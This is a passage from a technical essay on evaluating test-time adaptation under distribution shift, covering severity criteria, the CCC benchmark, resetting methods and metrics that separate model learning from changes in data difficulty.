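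Guan and Zhou drew each hospital's 20 batches from a single collection of images, so the experiment compares only two shifts. The reference value is also too low to serve as a noise floor, because they compared batches of reference images with a set that contained those same images. The low value inflates the multiples but doesn't affect the comparison between the two hospitals.

The model's confidence was a better guide to difficulty than the measured distance. Confidence, defined as how far predictions were from 50/50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped by 0.05 to 0.06 where the AUC fell sharply and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 where it didn't. Two hospitals are too few to establish a rule, and evaluators who use this signal should compute it with the frozen model, because methods such as Tent raise confidence directly.

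Nguyen and colleagues studied 14 shifts, half in ordinary tables such as bank and hospital records and half in images and texts that other networks had turned into tables of features. The classifiers, TabPFN and TabICL, read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Nguyen and colleagues called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which made seven harmful and seven benign.

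Nguyen and colleagues set an MMD test to raise a false alarm on 5% of unshifted batches. It detected most of the harmful shifts, with alarms in 68% to 100% of runs. But it also raised an alarm in every run for five of the seven benign shifts, including one in census income data where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Their detector, which they designed to respond to harm, did better overall but still raised an alarm in at least 98% of runs on a benign shift in bank records.

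These alarms show that a detectable shift need not be harmful but, like small p-values, they don't measure how large the shift is. The threshold for harm is also somewhat arbitrary, since two of the shifts classed as benign lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points. Bishi and colleagues cite similar findings from 2021 that MMD and the Fréchet distance predicted accuracy unreliably on images, and from 2022 that shift-detection scores were poor predictors on tabular data.

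### Why do the studies disagree?

Bishi and colleagues suggest that distance may predict difficulty across datasets even if it fails to do so within one. They cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and the loss of pretrained forecasters across datasets. The dynamic-graph result also compares whole datasets. Comparing datasets covers a wider range of distances, which makes a correlation easier to find, but the datasets also differ in difficulty, size and subject.

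Still, some comparisons within a single field do show a relationship. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) examines traffic-light controllers that learn by trial and error. When the total number of vehicles was fixed and only their distribution among traffic movements changed, a larger KS distance went with a lower throughput ratio. *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance* (2025) reports a similar trend over 20 scenarios, clearest for controllers that had learned from data. Its distance is based on a standard traffic-engineering formula for comparing vehicle counts.

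The choice between raw data and a model's features doesn't explain the disagreement either. The dynamic-graph and hospital studies both used a model's features. The dynamic-graph study found a strong correlation, but in the hospital study the larger Mahalanobis distance went with the better result. The traffic-light studies found a relationship using raw traffic data. Features remove some irrelevant changes, but an example's features can change a lot without bringing it any closer to the boundary between two classes.

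Difficulty explains more than measured distance does. Allowing for difficulty changed the correlation in *Severe but Harmless* from −0.47 to +0.02, and changing the false links weakened the dynamic-graph correlations. The traffic-light experiments have the same problem when the number of vehicles varies, because heavier traffic lengthens journeys under any controller, so the experiment with a fixed number of vehicles is more convincing. In a companion experiment with a fixed distribution, the controller did best at about 4,000 vehicles, close to its training conditions, and worse with either more or fewer. Lighter traffic should be easier to manage, so the worse results with fewer vehicles suggest that unfamiliarity also matters.

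Allowing for difficulty did not produce a positive correlation in *Severe but Harmless*, however. The variety of shifts in each comparison may explain the remaining difference. Weekends, off-peak hours and new sensors change traffic data in different ways, as two makes of scanner do with images. The controlled traffic-light experiment instead made one kind of change larger. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026) did much the same for detectors of radio interference and signal spoofing. The loss of AUC grew with the size of the shift in 42 of 52 combinations of detector and type of interference, with an average rank correlation of 0.50. The rate of collapse varied widely between detectors with similar original scores. AUC also fell most for the types of interference that were easiest to detect at first, since a detector that starts near chance has little AUC to lose.

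For a sequence that mixes two fixed distributions, as the label-shift schedules do, the relationship within one kind of change is exact. If the mixture P_a draws a share a of its examples from Q and the rest from P, its total variation from P is proportional to a. So is the change in a frozen classifier's error:

P_a(M) − P(M) = a[Q(M) − P(M)]

Doubling the distance therefore doubles the change in error. You can't tell from the distance whether the error rises or falls, or how steeply. Two sequences with different endpoints can cover the same distance but change the error in opposite directions, as in the example with the easier and harder classes.

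Even this guarantee does not apply to alterations such as rotation, because they are not mixtures. In Seq-to-Final, for instance, photographs rotated by 90° had a smaller measured distance from the originals than those rotated by 30°. An evaluator can therefore use distance to order the steps of a mixture, but needs a model's measured accuracy to compare different kinds of shift.

The correlations above all come from models that did not update during the test. For an adaptive model, difficulty also depends on how much of the loss it can recover, and distance may be a poor predictor of that. The weekend shift in LargeST-SD has the smallest distance of any shift in that dataset. Bishi and colleagues tested an adapter on it that updates on each window of past measurements. The adapter reduced Chronos-2's loss on weekdays by 13.1% but raised its weekend error from 26.1 to 27.8. Yet the weekend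 pattern was easy to learn from suitable data. A conventional traffic model trained on a sample that included weekends had an error of 15.4, compared with 29.3 when it was trained on an equal number of weekday examples. Separating a shift's difficulty from the model's learning therefore requires more than a distance between batches.

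## How are mild and extreme shifts chosen?

Measured distance is a poor guide to difficulty, so an evaluator who wants one mild shift and one extreme shift has to choose a criterion for severity. The criterion can be nominal severity, measured distance, the accuracy that a frozen model loses, or the gap between the frozen model and an oracle. The same shift can be mild by one criterion and extreme by another.

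### Four criteria

Nominal severity is easy to use because the evaluator sets it, but equal steps in the setting don't have equal effects. In *COD10K-C* (2026), a test of models that find camouflaged objects in photographs, two models' scores fell sharply between blur levels 3 and 4. *SwordBench* (2026), which evaluates ways of steering the internal representations of image models, takes its levels from ImageNet-C but chose among them partly by their effect on accuracy. Gaussian noise visibly reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, from level 3, while shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light) did so only from level 4. *SwordBench* used level 4 for both because the drop there was consistent across several models. It excluded level 5 because that level altered the images too drastically.

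Measured distance can show that a shift is detectable, but the frozen model's loss of accuracy measures the harm directly. It requires labels for the test data, and it combines damage that adaptation could repair with damage that it could not. Let A_orig be the frozen model's accuracy on the original data, A(0,t) its accuracy on the shifted data, and A*(t) the oracle's accuracy there. Then

A_orig − A(0,t) = [A*(t) − A(0,t)] + [A_orig − A*(t)]

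The first bracket is the gap that adaptation could close, and the second is the loss that remains even with ample labelled data. In *Wild-Time*, for instance, accuracy fell on both the yearbook portraits and hospital readmission, but training on all the periods helped only with the portraits. Both shifts are substantial when measured by the frozen model's loss, but only the portraits show a gap that an adaptive model could close.

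The gap is the most informative criterion, but it takes the most work to measure because each level of severity needs its own oracle. Under concept shift, it can also overstate how much adaptation can achieve without labels.

### "Mild" and "wild" in test-time adaptation

Research on adapting to unlabelled inputs often uses "mild" to describe how test inputs are mixed and batched, rather than how large the shift is. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, call a test mild if each batch contains many images with the same type of shift and randomly shuffled labels. A "wild" test mixes several types of shift, uses very small batches, or has unbalanced label proportions that change over time. They illustrate both settings with ImageNet-C at level 5, so even the "mild" test has the strongest corruption available. *Beyond Entropy* (2025) still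 defines wild tests by the same three conditions, with a batch size of one, and so do Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*.

Conditions such as batch size can break a model even when the distribution of the images stays the same. For example, normalisation statistics computed from only one or two images are very noisy. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) tested 12 batch sizes from 1 to 2,048 on satellite images with known dates. At the smallest sizes, methods that adapt a network's features did almost no better than random guessing.

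Severity still matters. Niu and colleagues ran Tent on a network whose normalisation layers treat each image separately, so that batch size could not distort the statistics. Tent worked well with level 3 Gaussian noise, but at level 5 it came to predict the same class for every image. Severity and "wildness" are therefore separate choices, and a test can vary one while holding the other fixed. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which introduced the DeYO method, did this by testing mixed corruptions at both level 3 and level 5.

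A harsh setting can also make a single run unreliable. Shamsi and colleagues ran DeYO five times on level 5 zoom blur with a batch size of one, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was almost the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. A comparison based on one seed could easily misrank two methods.

### Continually Changing Corruptions, step by step

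In their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), Press and colleagues set difficulty by a frozen model's accuracy. They apply two ImageNet-C corruptions to each image in sequence and divide the original five levels into steps of 0.25. Each corruption then has 21 settings, including zero, so an ordered pair of corruptions has 441 combinations of settings.

They measured how hard each combination is by applying it to the same 5,000 photographs and recording the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The 15 corruptions form 210 ordered pairs with 441 combinations each, which gives about 463 million images and matches the total they report. At an accuracy of 17%, each measurement has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

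The calibration gives a grid of accuracies for each pair of corruptions, and the benchmark follows a path across it. Suppose the target accuracy is 17%, and noise at level 3 with no blur gives exactly 17%. The next step can either lower the noise to 2.75 or raise the blur to 0.25. If these would give accuracies of 20% and 16% (invented figures), the path adds blur, because 16% is closer to the target. It continues in steps of 0.25 until only blur is left, and then a third corruption starts to replace the blur. The appendix gives a slightly different rule, which picks the whole path whose average accuracy is closest to the target. Under that rule, easier and harder steps can offset each other, so difficulty can vary more within a path than the average suggests.

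Press and colleagues built three levels this way, with the ResNet-50's accuracy near 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) and 2% (Hard). Each level has three speeds (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per step) and three random orders of corruptions, for nine runs per level and 27 in all. The 7.5 million images in each run all come from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Each photograph therefore appears 150 times on average, with different crops and corruptions, although Press and colleagues describe the process as generating long datasets without reusing images.

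Besides difficulty, the three levels differ in how often the corruption changes and perhaps in which corruptions they include. A path takes an average of 22.8 steps on Easy, 33.9 on Medium and 41 on Hard. At 2,000 images per step, an Easy run therefore goes through about 164 changes of corruption and a Hard run about 91. The 41 steps on Hard are the most that the grid allows, because every path runs from level 5 of one corruption to level 5 of the next. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) gives the targets as 40%, 20% and 0%, which would explain the maximum, since a target of 0% selects the hardest path available. The paper also lists only four types of corruption for Easy (three kinds of noise, and contrast), but 13 for Medium and 14 for Hard. That list may be incomplete, as Press and colleagues illustrate an Easy path that includes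 motion blur. If it is right, a method that handles noise but not blur could fail on the harder levels because of the type of corruption, and the failure would look like an effect of difficulty.

### How the regime changes the verdict

The next table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy with several adaptation methods. "Joined ImageNet-C" is the older sequence of 750,000 images, all at level 5. ETA is EATA without the penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values. CoTTA learns from averaged predictions and restores a small random share of the weights at every step. Periodic resetting, which Press and colleagues call RDumb, uses ETA but restores all the original weights every 1,000 batches.

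| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| BN-adapt | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| Periodic resetting | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On the older benchmark, ETA looks like one of the best methods. On CCC-Medium, it does 16 points worse than the frozen model, which does about equally well on both benchmarks. CoTTA is also a clear improvement over the frozen model on the older benchmark, but it collapses at every level of CCC.

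Periodic resetting works because ETA improves quickly and its accuracy then declines only slowly. On four corruptions that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images (200 batches). Resetting every 1,000 batches loses some accuracy while the model relearns, but errors can build up for at most 64,000 images. Accuracy on the tuning corruptions was 42.1% with resets every 125 batches, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

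### Difficulty or length?

Press and colleagues argue that the older benchmark is too short to reveal collapse. Its corruptions also change more abruptly than CCC-Medium's and vary more in difficulty. Length alone does not cause collapse, since ETA scored 41.4% on CCC-Easy and 1.1% on CCC-Medium, and the two runs are equally long.

Their figures suggest that length may not explain ETA's result on CCC-Medium at all. If 1.1% is the average over the whole run, ETA gave about 82,500 correct answers in 7.5 million images. Even if all of them came in the first 750,000 images, the length of the older benchmark, accuracy over that stretch would have been only 11%, compared with 43.8% on the older benchmark. ETA must then have collapsed within that stretch because of something about the images or their order.

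A later replication by Lim and colleagues suggests the opposite. ETA averaged 19.0% on CCC-Medium, with a spread of 6.9 points between runs. If ETA scores around 40% until it collapses and almost nothing afterwards, that average puts the collapse roughly halfway through, after more than three million images. The older benchmark is too short to have shown it. ETA's average is still slightly above the frozen model's 16.9%, so by that measure it did not collapse, although it may have been far below the frozen model by the end. Evaluators should therefore compare the two models throughout a run. Scoring the same stream after 750,000 images and again after 7.5 million would isolate the effect of length.

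BN-adapt helps separate the effect of length from the effect of the images, because it starts afresh on every batch and so can't accumulate damage. It scored 31.5% on the older benchmark and 27.9% on CCC-Medium, a drop of 3.6 points, while the frozen model lost only 0.7. Calibrating by frozen accuracy alone is therefore limited, because two sets of images can be equally hard for a frozen model and still differ in how much a simple adaptation recovers.

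Press and colleagues also built a toy example with two classes of points in a plane and a classifier that adapts by minimising entropy. With moderate noise, the classifier improved and stayed accurate. They then raised one noise setting from 4 to 25 and changed nothing else. The classifier improved at first, but then moved past the best solution and ended up confident and inaccurate. Detecting this collapse required both the higher setting and a long test.

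Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, offer an explanation of why severity matters for models such as CLIP. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike, so the model favours the same few classes for many of them. Suppose one class ranks first for every image in a batch. If L is the mean entropy of the predictions and p is the average probability of that class, then

p ≥ e^(−L)

Tent lowers L, the average entropy of the model's predictions. When L is 1 nat, the favoured class must have at least 37% of the probability on average, and when L is 0.1, at least 90%. These minimums hold only if every prediction favours the same class, so they apply to severe corruption and are of little use for mild shifts.

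Long exposure to severe corruption does not always cause collapse. Press and colleagues found that Tent had not collapsed after 100 million images on CIFAR-10-C at level 5. They take this as a reason to test on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

### Calibration belongs to one model

CCC-Medium is of medium difficulty only for a ResNet-50 or a similar model. A frozen vision transformer scores 42.0% on it, compared with 17.3% for a frozen ResNet-50. Across the nine architectures that Press and colleagues tested, frozen accuracy ranged from 12.2% to 47.8%. The models also rank differently on CCC-Hard, where one fell to 15.6% from 47.8% on Medium, while another fell only to 24.3% from 38.9%. Because the ranking changes, no single correction could convert the levels from one model to another.

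Whether a method helps can depend on the model's architecture. On CCC-Medium, EATA raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.3% to 35.4% but lowered the vision transformer's from 42.0% to 38.5%. Periodic resetting helped both, raising the transformer to 50.2%. An evaluator who tested only the ResNet-50 would have concluded that EATA was safe at this difficulty level.

Even models with the same architecture can differ in accuracy on the same benchmark. Lim and colleagues report 41.7% accuracy for their frozen vision transformer on CCC-Medium, almost the same as Press and colleagues, but 14.8% on CCC-Hard, where Press and colleagues report 22.0%. Different pretrained weights or image preparation could explain the gap. Calibration should therefore use the exact weights that the adaptive model will start from. Part of the calibration does carry over to vision transformers, since Press and colleagues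 note that their accuracy when frozen is also stable along these streams, though at a different level.

### Resetting methods in 2026

Two studies from 2026 try to improve on resetting at fixed intervals. Lim and colleagues' method, ASR, averages the model's raw class scores over a batch, converts the average to probabilities and measures how concentrated they are on a few classes. If the concentration exceeds its running average, ASR resets at least the half of the network nearest the output. It also pulls important weights back towards values they had earlier in the run.

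The table shows their results with a ResNet-50. ROID is a newer method that continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones.

| Method | Resetting | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | – | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | None | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA | Every 1,000 batches | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA | ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | None | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
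| ROID | Every 1,000 batches | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID | ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Whether periodic resetting helps, and how much ASR improves on it, both depend on the difficulty level. With ROID, periodic resetting does slightly worse than no resetting on Easy and Medium but nearly three points better on Hard. With ETA, ASR's lead over periodic resetting grows from 1.7 points on Easy to 7.3 on Hard.

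Some of ASR's lead on Hard may come from tuning. Lim and colleagues chose its settings on 5% of a run they call held out, but its speed and random seed match one of the nine Hard runs in the benchmark. Press and colleagues chose their reset interval of 1,000 batches on other corruptions. When Lim and colleagues reset every 20,000 batches but kept the rest of their method, they got 17.2% on one Hard run, compared with 21.4% for the full version. Choosing when to reset seems to help, but by less than the comparison with the 1,000-batch interval suggests.

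They also made a version of CCC in which each corruption lasts for a random length of time. On the original Hard runs with one random seed, periodic resetting had raised ROID's score from 9.6% to 14.0%. On the new version, it lowered the score slightly, from 16.5% to 16.0%. The regular timing of the original benchmark may therefore have favoured resets at regular intervals.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when the entropy of the predictions, or their divergence from a reference distribution, departs sharply from its recent average. The best version averaged 44.2% on CCC-Medium, compared with 41.6% for periodic resetting and 16.8% for the frozen model. Its lead over periodic resetting was 5.7 points at the fastest speed (1,000 images per step), 1.5 at 2,000 and 0.5 at 5,000. Mishra used only the Medium level and runs of one million images. At the slowest speed, such a run covers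 about six changes of corruption, too few to represent the 210 possible pairs. Mishra also compared reset thresholds on CCC-Medium itself, and the score varied by 1.4 points between them.

Besides CCC, Lim and colleagues built two tests from domains on which the frozen model scored poorly. From ImageNet-C at level 5, they kept the four corruptions on which the frozen ResNet-50 scored below 10%. From a collection of photographs, drawings and other kinds of image, they kept four of the six domains, those on which it scored below 50%. Each test repeats its four domains 20 times.

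They say that this selection makes difficulty consistent, but an upper limit on accuracy does so only loosely. The frozen model averages 3.1% on the selected corruptions and 32.5% on the selected domains. Yet continued adaptation with ETA did more damage on the domains, where accuracy fell from 41.2% on the first pass to 34.2% on the last. On the corruptions, it rose from 30.6% to 35.8%. Lim and colleagues suggest that collapse comes sooner on the domains because that test has fewer classes (109 instead of 1,000).

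Groups chosen by a frozen model's accuracy can also change with the dataset and model. When Lim and colleagues sorted corruptions into easy, medium and hard groups this way, impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) was in the hardest group for CIFAR-10 and the easiest for CIFAR-100.

### Nothing to repair, or nothing to learn from

A shift can be so mild that methods have little room to improve. If the frozen model scores 80% and the oracle 81%, the best adaptive model will gain about one point, and the differences between good methods will be even smaller. Measuring an accuracy near 80% with a standard error of a quarter of a point takes about 25,600 examples. In *COD10K-C*, two of the models scored about the same at levels 1 and 2 of Gaussian noise, and their scores diverged only at higher levels. Those models did not adapt, but the same problem would affect a comparison of adaptive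 models. A very mild shift is still useful for finding methods that do harm when there is little to fix.

At the other extreme, the altered data may contain too little information for any model to use. A frozen model's low accuracy does not prove this. The frozen ResNet-50 gets only about 1.5% of CCC-Hard right, yet BN-adapt reaches 6.8% without changing any learned weights, and ROID with ASR reaches 22.2%, so the images evidently contain a good deal of information that the frozen model fails to use. An oracle trained on CCC-Hard would show how much more usable information there is, but neither Press and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues report one.

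Low frozen accuracy makes collapse harder to see. Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy, so a complete collapse lowers accuracy by 34 points on CCC-Easy but by less than 1.5 on CCC-Hard. Low accuracy also makes percentage gains misleading. Lim and colleagues describe ASR's improvement over the next best method on CCC-Hard as 44%, but accuracy rose by 6.8 points, from 15.4% to 22.2%. For one set of runs with ETA, the corresponding gain over no resetting is 3,790%, because ETA alone scored 0.41%.

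A test can't rank methods that all score at the floor. On a very small vision transformer, ROID scored 0.10% on CCC-Hard with no resetting, with periodic resetting and with ASR. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. But the same network scored 2.3% with ETA alone, 4.5% with ETA and periodic resetting, and 5.3% with ETA and ASR, so ROID itself, or its settings for this network, must also have contributed.

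### A recommended procedure

This evidence supports the following procedure, which is a recommendation and not an established standard. The evaluator measures the noise floor, then sweeps severity from weak to strong, running a frozen model and an oracle at each level. They then pick the mild and extreme levels by written criteria, repeat the measurements with a second architecture, and fix the choice before testing any adaptive model.

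Suppose a hospital wants to test an adaptive pneumonia classifier, model A, on increasingly noisy chest X-rays. It has 2,000 labelled test X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. On the unaltered X-rays, model A is 90% accurate, and model B, which has a different architecture, is 91% accurate. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The hospital first measures the distance between two separate batches of unaltered films, using repeated shuffles to estimate the floor and its spread. It then adds noise at five levels and measures how far the noisy films are from the unaltered ones at each level. For each level and architecture, it trains an oracle on a large set of other labelled films with the same amount of noise.

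| Noise level | Distance (floor = 1) | Model A: frozen / oracle | Gap | Model B: frozen / oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 89% / 90% | 1 | 91% / 91% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 85% / 89% | 4 | 88% / 90% | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 77% / 87% | 10 | 84% / 88% | 4 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 64% / 82% | 18 | 76% / 85% | 9 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 52% / 61% | 9 | 60% / 66% | 6 |

The hospital defines the mild regime as the lowest level where the distance exceeds 99% of the shuffled distances and the gap is at least three points. With 2,000 films, a gap at the milder levels has a standard error of about one point, so a three-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital defines the extreme regime as the highest level where the frozen model is at least ten points above guessing and the oracle is within ten points of the original accuracy. The margin above guessing ensures that a collapse to a single answer would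 lower accuracy by at least ten points. The oracle condition ensures that the films still contain most of the information needed for diagnosis.

For model A, these criteria select level 2 as the mild regime, provided that it passes the shuffling test, and level 4 as the extreme regime. The gap falls from 18 points at level 4 to 9 at level 5, because the noise at level 5 hides much of the information even the oracle needs. Choosing by nominal severity, distance or the frozen model's loss would have made level 5 the extreme regime.

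For model B, the mild regime is level 3, since its gap at level 2 is only two points. The extreme regime is level 4, as for model A, but the gap there is half as large. To find out which model copes better with the same films, the hospital should use the same levels for both. To test whether an adaptation method works equally well on both architectures at similar difficulty, it should choose the levels separately for each model, using smaller steps of noise to bring the gaps closer together. It should publish both sets of measurements in either case.

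Before running an adaptive model, the hospital records the levels along with the batch size, label proportions, mixing of shifts, order, speed, length and random seeds. Otherwise, a developer could try every level and report the one where a new method looks best, just as *Wild-Time* used the cutoffs that produced the largest drops. The hospital tunes the adaptive methods on a different alteration, such as blur. To separate difficulty from length, it runs both regimes for the same number of batches and scores each run at the same points, for example after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 batches.

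## Did the model adapt, or did the data become easier?

Suppose the hospital's pneumonia classifier has an AUC of 0.6 on last year's test films and, after an update, 0.8 on this year's. The update may have improved the model, or this year's films may be easier to classify. We can't tell which from the two scores alone, because both the model and the test data changed.

Testing every version on last year's films would keep the difficulty constant, but those films may no longer represent the hospital's current patients. The scores would also become less trustworthy each time the films were reused. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes experiments in which developers repeatedly retrained models and tested them on the same small dataset. The measured AUC rose well above the true value because the models fit that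 dataset's quirks. Thresholdout, which limits what developers learn from each test, reduced the bias but made the estimates less precise.

### A score for every model on every dataset

Burgon and colleagues keep the old versions and test them on the new data. Let S(M_v | D_w) be the score of model version v on dataset version w. These scores form the same kind of table as A(i,j), with any measure of performance in place of accuracy. They define three measurements for the model after update V:

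learning = S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_{V−1} | D_V)

potential = S(M_{V−1} | D_{V−1}) − S(M_{V−1} | D_V)

retention = Σ_{v=0}^{V−1} w_v S(M_V | D_v)

Learning is the new model's lead over the previous one on the current data. Potential is the amount by which the previous model's score falls when it moves to the current data, so it is negative if the new data are easier for that model. Retention is a weighted average of the new model's scores on earlier datasets, with weights w_v that add up to 1 and shrink in proportion to e^(−0.5) for each step back in time. (The printed formula leaves the oldest dataset out of the normalisation, which would make the weights add up to more than 1. This is presumably a slip.)

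Adding and subtracting S(M_{V−1} | D_V) splits the change in the reported score into two parts:

S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_{V−1} | D_{V−1})
= [S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_{V−1} | D_V)] − [S(M_{V−1} | D_{V−1}) − S(M_{V−1} | D_V)]
= learning − potential

The table applies this to a rise from 0.6 to 0.8. The first two rows follow examples by Burgon and colleagues, and the third is an invented case in which the data become harder.

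| What changed | Old model, old data | Old model, new data | New model, new data | Learning | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier data | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Better model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Harder data, much better model | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Only the middle score, which is the old model's score on the new data, distinguishes the three cases. A hospital that reports a single score per release does not measure this middle score.

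### Learning can add up to nothing

DIDSR's *VIGILANT*, a toolkit from the FDA division where Burgon and colleagues work, calculates the measurements from a full table of scores. Its documentation includes this made-up example to show the input format:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Model 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

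The reported scores along the diagonal are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The model improved in the first update, but its score stayed at 0.6 because learning and potential were both 0.2, so the improvement only offset the harder data. For the second update, learning was 0.7 and potential was 0.4.

Total learning over the two updates is therefore 0.9. Yet model 1, which had no updates, scores 0.9 on dataset 3, the same as model 3. The first update had lowered the score on that kind of data from 0.9 to 0.2, and the second restored it. Total learning includes this recovery but not the earlier drop, because dataset 3 had not arrived when the drop occurred. The evaluator should also calculate S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_0 | D_V), the lead over the original frozen model, where M_0 is the first version (model 1 in this table).

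Retention has a similar limitation. It measures the score on old data rather than the change in that score, so a model that fell from 0.9 to 0.8 gets the same retention as one that always scored 0.8. It also gives more weight to recent data. After four updates, the original dataset has only about 10% of the total weight, so a drop of 0.2 on it lowers retention by just 0.02. Publishing the individual scores on old datasets avoids both problems.

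### Three experiments with mixed X-ray populations

Burgon and colleagues tried the measurements on chest X-rays from two repositories. They defined each population by its repository and by whether its images were taken with computed or digital radiography. Each experiment had five steps, an initial model and four updates. Each step used 1,050 patients for training, 150 for validation and 300 for testing. They repeated each experiment 25 times and measured performance by AUC.

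Burgon and colleagues used real X-rays but simulated the population shifts by mixing populations in proportions they chose. The experiments therefore test whether the measurements respond sensibly to a known change, not whether hospital populations change this way.

In the first experiment, one population gradually replaced another. Performance and retention stayed fairly stable. Potential was highest at the first update, when the new population arrived, and learning closely followed potential.

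The second experiment used the same data but froze all but the last layer of the network after the initial training. Performance now declined gradually, and learning never reached potential. Burgon and colleagues attribute the decline to the shortfall in learning, but by the identity above, learning is below potential whenever the score falls. The first experiment provides better evidence for this explanation, because an unrestricted network kept up with the same data. Retention was roughly stable in both experiments, so the results give little support to their further claim that freezing the layers improves retention at the expense of learning.

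The third experiment changed the population faster, moving through three populations in the same five steps. Learning and potential jumped at updates 1 and 3, when new populations appeared, and dipped at updates 2 and 4. Performance peaked at update 2, where potential was lowest, so Burgon and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to easier data. Performance fell slightly at update 3 even though learning rose sharply, so someone comparing the two updates by performance alone would have preferred update 2, when the model learned less.

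None of the experiments controls for extra training. Each update exposes the network to more X-rays, which might improve it even if the population stayed the same. To test this, an evaluator could update a copy of the previous model with an equal number of X-rays from the old population. If the copy improved as much on X-rays from the new population as the updated model did, the improvement would be real but would come from extra training rather than adaptation to the shift.

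Measuring small values of learning or potential also takes more data than most hospitals would have for each release. An AUC of 0.8 measured on 300 patients, half with the disease, has a standard error of about 0.026. Potential compares scores on two datasets, so its standard error is about 0.036 if the datasets share no patients. Learning is usually more precise, because both models are tested on the same films and tend to make some of the same mistakes.

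### Comparing an old model with newer ones

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, start from a similar problem in dated data. When a model's accuracy falls in later years, the model may be out of date or the later data may be harder. They compare the old model with a fresh one, which the same method has trained up to the year of the test:

g(t,τ) = A(t,τ) / A(τ,τ)

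They cap this ratio at 1. They call the fresh model an "oracle", but it is trained only on the data the method would normally have by year τ, which may be quite limited. They build three metrics from these accuracies.

The Temporal Adaptation Score (TAS) compares the averages over the next n periods:

TAS_t = Σ_{k=1}^n A(t,t+k) / Σ_{k=1}^n A(t+k,t+k)

The Stability Horizon is the longest gap at which the old model still has at least a share δ of the fresh model's accuracy:

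SH_δ(t) = max{h ≥ 0 : g(t,t+h) ≥ δ}

The Drift Horizon adds up the old model's departures from its original accuracy, ignoring a small tolerance ε each time, until the total C_h passes a threshold κ:

C_h = max(0, C_{h−1} + |A(t,t+h) − A(t,t)| − ε), with C_0 = 0

DH_t = min{h : C_h > κ}

Suppose a model scores 82% in its own year and 76%, 72% and 60% in the next three years, while fresh models score 80%, 75% and 70% in those three years. Its TAS is 208/225, or 92%. With δ = 0.9, its Stability Horizon is two years, because the ratios of its scores to the fresh models' scores are 0.95, 0.96 and 0.86. With ε = 2 points and κ = 10 points, C_h reaches 4 in the first year and 12 in the second, so the Drift Horizon is also two years.

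The Drift Horizon brings back the ambiguity that the other two metrics are meant to remove, because it compares the model with its own past rather than with a fresh model. If the old model had matched the fresh ones exactly, C_h would still have reached 15 by the third year because the data became harder. Because the Drift Horizon uses an absolute value, a rise in accuracy can also trigger it. The Stability Horizon has a smaller flaw. Its formula picks the last period above the threshold, so a model that fails in year two and recovers in year six gets a horizon of six years.

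### What the metrics found in portraits and satellite images

On the yearbook portraits, Iovine and colleagues focus on a pipeline that combines learned image features with a classifier for data streams. When the stream reached about 1970, the pipeline scored about 99% on portraits from that year and 77% on later ones, but its TAS was close to 90%. They attribute the drop largely to harder data.

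These figures imply that fresh models averaged about 86% on the later years. The fresh models therefore shared about 13 points of the 22-point drop, and the other 9 were due to the old model being out of date. But the 13 points need not mean that the later portraits are intrinsically harder. When Yao and colleagues trained a model on all periods, it scored almost 95% on portraits from after 1970. That figure may be inflated by overlap with the training data, but it suggests that the fresh models could have done better with more examples.

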